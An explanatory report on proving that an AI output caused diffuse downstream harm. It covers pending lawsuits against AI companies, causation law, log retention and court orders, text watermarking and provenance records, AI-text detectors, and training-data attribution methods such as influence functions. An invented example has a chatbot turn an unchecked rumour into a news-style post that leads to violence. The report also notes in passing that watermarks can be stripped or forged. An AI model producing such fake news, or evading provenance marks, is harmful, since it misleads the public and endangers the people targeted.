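# Attributing Diffuse Downstream Harm to an AI Output

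## From output to injury: the links that must be proved

Attributing harm to an AI output means determining whether the output contributed to an injury, how much it contributed, and who should be held responsible. An output is any text, image, code or action that an AI system produces in response to an input. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to someone who then takes it, the path from output to injury is short. The path is longer when someone acts on the output, others repeat it, a platform spreads it and a stranger gets hurt. Each person, company or system whose act comes between the output and the harm is an intermediary.

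The parties closest to the output are the developer who trains the model, the deployer who offers it in a product, and the user. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### The suits now pending

American courts already face many such claims, and the number has grown fast. In early November 2025, the *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), a running list on a blog, showed 13 product-liability suits and 6 defamation suits. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 suits, according to a tracker cited in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an essay from the free-speech organisation FIRE, which argues against broad liability for chatbots. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in September that 30 new suits over the Tumbler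 Ridge school shooting had brought the company's total of consumer-harm cases above 50. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 more complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. California's attorney general sued in November, calling the company a "public nuisance" (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

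Adding the later filings to the August figure gives roughly 140. This total is imprecise because it combines different kinds of cases. One of the October complaints is a proposed class action over children's data, and the states mainly allege false claims about safety. Trackers also differ in what they include. Law professor Ed Lee's tracker covers suits over a defendant's use of AI software as well as suits against AI companies, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026). The consulting firm J.S. Held gives a much larger figure, 468, but EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026) shows that the firm tracks AI disputes of every kind, with copyright and training data still central.

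Eight states sued OpenAI after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Whether private plaintiffs recover anything similar from AI developers depends heavily on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a post from the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology, predicts that causation will likely decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims.

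### The rumour example

Some pending cases have short causal chains. Tone mentions a Florida pastor who blames his pulmonary embolism on medical advice from ChatGPT, so the user and the injured person are the same man. The rumour example, which is invented, has a longer chain and shows more of the difficulty.

A user hears a claim about a migrant hostel and, without checking it, asks a chatbot to turn it into a post that reads like a news report. The chatbot writes the post, and three accounts publish it. A platform recommends it to 400,000 people. Two hundred people gather outside the hostel, and someone in the crowd injures a worker.

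The person who injured the worker is responsible, whatever happened earlier in the chain. The dispute is over whether responsibility also falls on the other people in the crowd, the platform, the three accounts, the user, the company that offered the chatbot, or the company that trained the model.

### Two kinds of diffuse harm

Harm can be "diffuse" in two senses, which require different evidence. The worker's injury is a single, identifiable harm, but it is diffuse because many actors stand between it and the output. An investigator can in principle trace the post from the chatbot to the injury on the pavement outside the hostel, and the claim fails if any step cannot be proved.

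Harm can also build up from many contributions, each too small to notice. Suppose the same chatbot writes slightly slanted posts about migrants for thousands of users over a year. No single post moves anyone to act, but hostility in the region rises a little and assaults rise with it. An investigator who traced one assault back would probably find no particular post behind it. The increase would appear only in a comparison between places or periods. Some of the states' allegations against OpenAI seem to be of this kind. Bernard and Hendrix list harm to critical thinking among the complaints, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that from one conversation.

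In the rumour example, at most one in 2,000 of the 400,000 people who received the recommendation turned up. With a suitable experiment, the platform's engineers might estimate that the recommendation added, say, 120 people to the crowd, and still be unable to name any of them. That estimate would be more useful to a regulator than to the worker, who has to connect the post to one particular injury.

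### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty as the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking whether each official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who often knew little and could have changed little, and blaming the whole institution, which leaves no one in particular to answer.

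AI supply chains make those questions harder to answer. One firm may assemble the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a particular trade and a fourth build it into a product with its own standing instructions. All of them influence the output, as does the user. An engineer can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code and the person who wrote it, but a language model's behaviour results from training as a whole and can seldom be traced that way. The records are also scattered. The developer knows what went into training but may never see the deployer's instructions, and if the user runs a downloaded copy of the model at home, neither company has a log of the conversation.

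Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues against treating the AI system as the one that caused the harm. Kim calls the harm "AI-mediated" because people build, sell and use the system, and sees the main obstacle as causation that runs from the conduct of many people at once. If judges and legislators accept that AI is autonomous and unpredictable, Kim warns, they will overlook human conduct that led to the output and fail to allocate liability for it. The European Parliament has moved in Kim's direction. In 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems needed no legal personality, because the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. That seems right, but a court must still work out which people's conduct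 led to the harm.

AI agents, which act as well as produce text, change the causal chain again. An agent with a social media login could write and publish the hostel post without any human deciding to post those words. This removes an intermediary and might make causation easier to prove. But each time an agent hands part of its task to another agent, human or artificial, it adds a link to the chain. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether agents may delegate in this way and who should be liable when harm results.

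### Accountability, cause and proof

Accountability means having to answer for an outcome by explanation, correction, penalty or compensation. Liability is its legal form. A platform that explained in public why it had recommended the hostel post, and then changed its recommendation system, would have given some account of itself without owing the worker anything. A company can also pay damages without explaining anything.

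Most of the pending injury suits rest on negligence, strict product liability or both. In negligence, as Tone sets out, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the developer was at fault. Both theories require proof of causation, which American courts divide into two parts.

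A factual cause is a condition that contributed to the harm, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test alone is far too broad to decide responsibility, since under it the firm that built the hostel and the utility that powered the data centre are both factual causes of the worker's injury. Courts use proximate cause to limit how far responsibility extends along such a chain. They look mainly at whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct, and whether someone else's later act should relieve the earlier actor of responsibility. Better evidence can settle a dispute about factual cause, but it can't settle one about proximate cause in the same way, because that is partly a judgement about where responsibility ought to stop.

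Commentators already disagree about what AI developers can foresee. Tone argues that the developer of a general-purpose model has much less reason to expect a particular attack than the publisher of a manual for that attack, even if both contain the same information. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column, stress how often the heads of AI companies have warned the public about their own products, and expect plaintiffs to read those warnings to juries. Part of the difference is that Tone has a specific target in mind, while the warnings are general. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not its details, so a great deal would depend on how the judge described that kind. It is easy to foresee that users will produce inflammatory fake news, but much harder to foresee that a crowd will attack a particular hostel.

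Proving causation may not be enough. Tone recounts *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two foragers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms it identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. The causal chain was very short, but they lost because the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy.

How sure the court must be depends on the type of case. In a civil suit, the plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" or, in England, the "balance of probabilities"). A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard that courts generally refuse to express as a number, and for most serious crimes must also prove the defendant's state of mind. California requires an intermediate standard, "clear and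 convincing evidence", for punitive damages. A court could therefore order the writer of the hostel post to pay the worker on evidence that falls well short of what a conviction requires.

Long chains run into some awkward arithmetic. Let p₁ be the probability that the first link holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. The probability that all five hold is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

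If each of the five links has a probability of 0.8 given the links before it, the probability that all five hold is only about 0.33. For that figure to exceed one half, each link needs a probability of a little over 0.87. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this difficulty in 1977 as an objection to treating legal proof as ordinary probability. American judges generally tell jurors to consider the elements of a claim one by one and do not ask them to multiply the probabilities. But causation is a single element however many links it contains, and the defence can fairly point out that a story with five uncertain steps is less likely than any one of the steps.

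### The five links

In the rumour example, the worker would have to prove five links for a claim to reach the model's developer. The people the worker would be suing hold much of the evidence.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System to words | Conversation logs, account records, model version | Deployer, developer, user |
| Design or data to words | Training records, safety tests, product instructions, reruns of the same request | Developer, deployer |
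| Words to a person's act | Drafts, private messages, testimony, signs of an earlier plan | User, the three accounts |
| Act to spread | Recommendation and sharing logs, experiments on the feed | Platform |
| Spread to injury | Phones, video, interviews, medical records | Police, hospital, people in the crowd |

The first link to prove is that this chatbot, and not another one or a human writer, produced the post. That may take minutes with the user's conversation history, but without it the worker has only the text. According to EconoTimes, the records J.S. Held recommends for AI disputes include system logs, model versions, prompts and outputs, which the firm says may bear on technical causation.

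The user supplied the claim about the hostel. The chatbot added a headline and a neutral tone, which made the post look like a report that somebody had checked. Even after establishing whose system wrote the post, the worker would need to prove that a choice in training or product design led the chatbot to present the claim this way, perhaps with evidence that the developer had tested for such requests and left the behaviour alone.

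The link from words to act depends on whether the chatbot's output influenced the people behind the three accounts to post the rumour. If one of them had already written their own version and swapped in the chatbot's text at the last minute, the output made little difference to that person's decision to post, though it may have made the post more convincing to others. The evidence would normally be in private messages and drafts, which people often delete.

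The spread of the post is better documented, because the platform records it. Investigators can use its logs to separate readers who came through recommendations from those who followed the accounts or got the post from a friend. The logs cannot directly show how far the post would have travelled without recommendations, so someone has to run an experiment or build an estimate.

The final link includes two decisions, to go to the hostel and to hurt someone there. The attacker may never have seen the post. The causal chain can still hold, since a person can join a crowd that gathered because of the post. But the worker must then prove that without the post, the crowd would not have formed, or would have been too small or too calm for the injury to happen.

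The worker must prove all five links only against the developer, which is often the party with the most money. Against the attacker, the worker need only prove the attack and the resulting injury. A claim against the platform starts at the recommendation, and it hardly matters there whether a person or a machine wrote the post. Against the user, the worker must prove who asked for the text and what followed from it, but not how the model was trained.

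## Proving which system produced the words

In the rumour example, the best proof of the first link is the conversation in which the chatbot wrote the post. A provider's log can connect the text to a specific account and time. Without the log, the worker must rely on marks that the developer built into the text or attached to a file, or on software that analyses only style. Style can suggest that some AI system wrote the post, but it is poor evidence of which one.

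### What the logs hold

A log normally contains the user's prompts and the system's responses. For customers who use its models through a programming interface (API), OpenAI may also store data derived from the conversation, such as the results of automated misuse checks. The prompts matter as much as the responses because they would show whether the user gave the chatbot a bare claim about the hostel or pasted in a finished post and asked it to fix the spelling. The log would identify the account, but not necessarily the person who typed the prompts.

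OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, and then normally erases it within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API customers for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for deleted conversations with its chatbot Claude, but up to two years for any that its automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy. Anthropic might therefore keep a flagged request for inflammatory fake news longer than a harmless request.

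Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer generally stores no prompts or responses. If the hostel chatbot ran under this arrangement, only the deployer could have a copy. Anthropic narrowed this option in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models. Anthropic's stated reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

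Thirty days is short compared with the time a lawsuit takes. If the user deleted the conversation the morning after the attack and the worker found a lawyer six weeks later, the log would probably be gone.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can order an AI company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation in January 2025, but on 13 May she told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. Wang explained that OpenAI had not said it would keep such data without an order, and that the publishers had suggested in their latest letter that the volume of deleted conversations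 was significant (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, and the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, reports that the negotiated terms required OpenAI to retain logs it had already set aside, with an exclusion for Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area.

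The publishers then had to fight for access. In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations from the tens of billions it retains. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, but the court rejected the argument that it had to choose the least burdensome method. In March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly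 false" in a statement quoted in O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026).

A sample like that would do little to help the worker prove the first link. It might show how readily ChatGPT turns unchecked claims into news reports, which is relevant to the chatbot's design. But if OpenAI holds 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the one about the hostel. Even if it did, the user's name would be missing.

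### Who can obtain a particular conversation

Police have the easiest route to the records. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, American authorities need a warrant for the content of conversations but only a subpoena for account details. They can also ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

An investigator can sometimes start from the words and work back to the account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of child-abuse sites, who described some of his ChatGPT use. The government gave OpenAI two distinctive prompts and their responses, and asked for the matching account. Police could try the same with the hostel post. Pfefferkorn considered the warrant properly limited because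 the long, specific responses made a false match very unlikely, but worried that later warrants would cover everyone who had typed a common phrase.

Government requests to OpenAI are growing from a small base. Pfefferkorn counts 71 of all kinds in the second half of 2024. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content and 620 for account data in the first half of 2026.

The worker, as a private litigant, is in a weaker position. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US statute, bars communications providers from disclosing the content of users' messages, with exceptions for law enforcement but none for civil subpoenas. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) concludes that the Act probably covers chatbot providers but notes that no reported decision squarely settles the point. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn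 (2026) also thinks that prompts and responses count as protected content.

The usual workaround is to sue the user and demand the conversation from them. American courts have made litigants hand over pager messages and emails held by outside companies, reasoning that a person who can retrieve a message controls it. OpenAI may object to a request for an opponent's data if the litigant has not tried this first, and it warns that a name, phone number or IP address alone may not be enough to find an account (OpenAI, 2026). The worker may know only the names of the three accounts that published the post, and would have to identify the user before asking for anything. If the worker sues OpenAI, the company must give evidence as a party, but it would probably resist handing over an identifiable stranger's conversation. EU product law also lets claimants seek court-ordered disclosure.

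### How a statistical watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random in line with those probabilities. A statistical watermark puts that pick partly under the control of a secret key. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, the scheme that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. It works as follows:

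1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The seed gives each candidate token a series of scores, which in the simplest version are all 0 or 1.
3. The software draws a batch of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear many times.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher first score advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The winners compete again on their second score, and so on until one token remains. The chatbot prints that token.

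The detector needs the key and the text, but not the original conversation. It recalculates the seed at each position, finds the scores of the token that appears there, and averages them. In unmarked text the average should be close to 0.5, since the writer's choices didn't depend on the key. In marked text it should be higher.

A simplified version with one round shows why length matters. When the two candidates are different tokens, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one scores 1, so the winner scores 0.75 on average. When they are the same token the average stays at 0.5. If the candidates match 60% of the time, the expected average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. For a text of n tokens, the detector can measure how far the average lies above chance:

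z = (average − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

An average of 0.6 over 100 tokens gives z = 2, and about one unmarked text in 44 would score that high by chance. The same average over 400 tokens gives z = 4, which about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach by chance. The real scheme uses many rounds and gets more evidence from each token, but a short post still provides little evidence. A text with only one natural wording, such as a quotation, also provides little, because the candidates nearly always match.

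Google tested the scheme on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. It made the tool public in October 2024, so other developers can run it with their own keys (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024).

A match points to whoever holds the key, which makes it far better evidence for the first link than a finding that "an AI" wrote the post. But the developer normally holds the key, so the worker might need the defendant's help to run the test.

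### Signed provenance records

Images, audio and video can carry a signed record of their origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that creates a file writes a record of which tool made it and what edits followed. It adds a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint. If somebody has changed the content without updating the record, the new fingerprint won't match the recorded one.

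A valid signature is strong evidence that the named signer issued the record. It does not prove that the picture is truthful, and a missing record proves almost nothing, because many platforms strip this data from uploaded files. The standard is also less useful for the hostel post, since people copy and paste words without the file that held them. If the user had also asked for a fake photograph of the hostel, the photograph might be traceable to its source even if the text was not.

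### Detectors and the base rate

Style detectors don't require the developer's cooperation. Engineers train some on large collections of human and AI text, while others measure how predictable each word is to a language model. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it that July.

Newer tools are much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on writing of many kinds and lengths. Only Pangram could hold false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy on AI text. Experienced readers can also do well. Jenna Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that a majority vote of five people who often used ChatGPT for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles. With a sample that size, the true error rate could be nearly 2%, and an article gives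 a reader far more evidence than a short post does.

Even a low error rate can mislead when AI-written posts are rare. Take 1,000 posts, of which 5% are AI-written, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 45 of the 50 AI-written posts and, on average, 9.5 of the 950 human ones:

45 / (45 + 9.5) ≈ 0.83

About 83% of the flagged posts are AI-written. If only 1% of all posts were AI-written, that share would drop to 48%. If OpenAI's 2023 classifier had been applied to the first set of posts, about 13% of the posts it flagged would have been AI-written.

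The 83% figure is above the one-half threshold for a civil case, but it supports only the claim that some AI system wrote the post. If the defendant's chatbot writes 60% of all AI-written posts, the chance that it wrote this one is 0.83 × 0.6, or about one half, so the worker has not clearly proved even the first link. Courts are also wary of figures that describe a group rather than the event in dispute. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said a bus had forced her off the road at night, and the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough to show that the bus was the defendant's.

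A detector is more useful alongside other evidence. Suppose the user paid for a chatbot and was online just before the post appeared, and a judge put the probability of AI authorship at 50% on those facts alone. The same flag would then raise it to about 99%, provided the error rates held for posts of this kind. American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, but a rate measured on long, unedited passages is weak evidence of the rate for an edited post of 80 words.

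In a criminal case, a one-in-six chance of error leaves room for reasonable doubt. A prosecutor could still use the flag as a lead and then seek a warrant for the log.

### Where the evidence fails

Suppose the first account pastes the chatbot's hostel post unchanged, the second translates it and the third publishes a screenshot of it. The pasted text keeps any watermark. Translation removes most of the watermark because it replaces nearly all the tokens, and heavy rewriting has a similar effect. The screenshot loses any signed record attached to the original, but software can still read the words from the image and test them for a watermark. A screenshot of the chat window is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone can alter the text on a web page before capturing it.

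Attribution is harder with openly downloadable models. When a user runs one at home, no company has a log, and the user controls the software that picks each token, so they can leave out the watermark. Unless police find the conversation on the user's computer, the worker may have only a style detector. Agents scatter the evidence further, and some researchers have proposed provenance records that follow a task from one agent to the next.

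People can deliberately remove or weaken watermarks, so a text with no detectable watermark could still come from a system that watermarks everything. Researchers have also shown that outsiders can forge some watermarks, and a developer facing a positive test would surely raise this possibility.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. It also requires clear labels on deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed extra time for systems already on the market, so a missing mark on output generated that autumn does not by itself prove a breach.

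The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June and presents it as practical steps towards compliance (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing that a company has complied (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

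The hostel post is text about a matter of public interest, but the labelling duty covers people who use AI professionally, so a private user would probably not have to label it. The provider's duty to mark the text does not depend on who the user is. Article 50 does not require anyone to keep conversations. The Act's separate logging rules are for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and have not yet taken effect.

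California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day as Article 50. It covers generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must offer users a visible label and embed a hidden one that identifies the provider, the system and version, and the time of creation where technically feasible. They must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. That is close to what the worker needs for the first link. But the duties apply to images, video and audio, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, so they would help with a fake photograph of the hostel but not with the post. Lawmakers are already considering changes, but as enacted, the law will also require large platforms, from January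 2027, to show users the provenance data they find in files and will bar them from knowingly removing it.

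## Tracing an output back to training data and design choices

Suppose the log shows that the chatbot wrote the hostel post. To hold the developer liable, the worker must also connect the post to something the developer did, such as choosing the training data, rewarding certain answers during training, or adding instructions and safeguards afterwards. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. An engineer can test the instructions and safeguards more directly, by changing one of them and running the conversation again.

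### Retraining without the example

The ideal test for training data is leave-one-out retraining, which applies the but-for test literally. An engineer deletes one example, retrains the model from scratch, and compares how the two models respond to the same request. If the new model is much less likely to write the hostel post, the example contributed to it. Testing every example this way is impractical for a large model, because each one needs its own training run and the model learns from billions of documents.

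The comparison also needs a numerical measure, normally the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. The loss on the hostel post depends on every word in it, including the street name, whereas the worker's complaint is that the chatbot presented an unchecked claim as news. A better measure might be how much more probable the post is than a version that calls the claim unconfirmed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a similar contrast in tests on small language models and found it essential for tracing some grammatical patterns but unnecessary for others.

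### The influence-function estimate

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the finished model, without any retraining. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Take a model trained on n examples, and let L(z) be its loss on training example z. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss is as low as possible, like a ball settling at the bottom of a valley. The slope there is zero in every direction. The estimate then takes four steps:

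1. Give example z slightly more weight, by an amount ε. The slope at the old resting point is now ε∇L(z). The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter changes.
2. The parameters shift until the slope is zero again. They move less where the valley is steep, and the Hessian H, a table of the valley's curvature, records the steepness. The shift is about −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
3. Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the shift becomes (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).
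4. Multiply that shift by the gradient of the loss on the output under investigation.

The result is:

change in loss on the output ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive number means that the output would have been less likely without the example.

A one-parameter model illustrates the approximation's error. Suppose the model is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 to find the value with the smallest average squared error. That value is their mean, 5. Removing the 9 would lower it by 2, to 3. The influence formula estimates a drop of only 4/3, because it treats the removal as a tiny change even though the 9 is a third of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

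Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. But the derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Large neural networks normally meet neither condition.

### Making the estimate affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far more than any computer can store, so researchers have looked for methods that don't require storing the full matrix.

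EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces that table with two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, which together have two million entries. Another pass through the data corrects the scale of the result. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this method to apply influence functions to models of 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. They acknowledged that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks and describe smaller changes around the trained model. They also searched only a fraction of the training data.

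TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to a much shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters. *TRAK* (2023), by Park and colleagues, applies the method to image classifiers and to language models such as BERT, and acknowledges that its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits.

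Datamodels trace outputs to training data without using gradients. Engineers train many models, each on a random part of the data, and record how each one responds to the same input. They then fit a formula that gives every training example a weight and predicts the response by adding up the weights of the examples present. For an image classifier, *Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas and colleagues, reports a near-perfect match between these predictions and the average response of 100 newly trained models. The drawback is that training so many models takes a lot of computation.

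### How well the estimates match retraining

The usual check on these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Engineers remove a random share of the training data, perhaps 1%, retrain the model and record its loss on the chosen output. They repeat this with many different random removals. For each removal the attribution method also predicts the loss, by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples. The score compares the two rankings:

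LDS = rank correlation (predicted losses, actual losses)

A score of 1 means the method ranked every removal correctly, and a score near 0 is no better than guessing. The score doesn't measure the size of the effects, so a method can rank removals well and still misestimate how much any of them matters.

Until 2025, most scores for large neural networks were low. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) raised them sharply by working backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final output. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) then used 400 retrained models to compare MAGIC with three methods that need less compute, all on the same task. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) focused on scale instead, compressing gradients enough to handle a 70-billion-parameter model.

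| Method | Model and training data | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma, 2 billion parameters, instruction examples | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
| SOURCE, which approximates the training run in a few segments | Same | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | Same | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| TrackStar, which compresses gradients | Same | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
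| LoRIF | GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text | 0.34 | Li and colleagues |
| LoRIF | Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Retraining too costly | Li and colleagues |

MAGIC has by far the highest scores, but both come from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. They provide little evidence of how well it works on the enormous body of text that a model learns from first. Its score of 0.97 is for removing 1% of the data, and accuracy falls as more is removed. A correlation of 0.26, by contrast, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rank.

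Li and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model for one more step on the examples that their method, LoRIF, ranked highest, then checked whether the answer became more probable. LoRIF scored 0.39% on this test, against 0.18% for an older method. This is evidence that the ranking finds examples that can affect the answer, but it doesn't establish what the model would have done without them.

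Quirke and colleagues ran a more persuasive check on a 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on text that included biosecurity material and used MAGIC to find the most influential tenth of the tokens. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random tenth.

MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as the training run for each output it examines. That might be manageable for one hostel post and a modest fine-tuning run, but a state attorney general with thousands of conversations would need far more. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by measuring well-chosen combinations of outputs and estimating the individual results from those. The largest language model they tested had 92 million parameters.

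### Finding copies

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to search the training data for the output's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches trillions of tokens for exact matches with parts of a response.

An exact match may show that the model had the chance to copy a passage, but not that it would have written something else without that passage. The hostel post might share the phrase "residents have raised concerns" with 10,000 news articles, and deleting any one of them would not change the post. The search also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than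 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

Text search is still a good way to find leads, and it sometimes beats gradient methods. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. Keyword search found those documents more reliably than standard gradient methods because the facts contained distinctive words. The hostel post, however, has few distinctive words apart from those the user supplied.

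### When many documents teach the same thing

Yu and colleagues also varied how many documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50, it recovered less than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Recall was low partly because the methods averaged their scores over every word in a document, which diluted the scores of the few words that mattered. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, so better methods may solve part of the problem.

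Repetition also creates a difficulty that no method can remove. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them may have no effect, and the but-for test would then identify none of them as a cause. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale when they trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Among the facts that did depend on the missing sentences, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained both names. The researchers warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

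The chatbot almost certainly learned its news style, including how to write a headline, from many training examples rather than a single newspaper article. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many sequences, which suggests that typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a handful of texts. The worker would do better to ask about a group of examples, such as a fine-tuning set that rewarded the model for following every request to write in the style of a news report.

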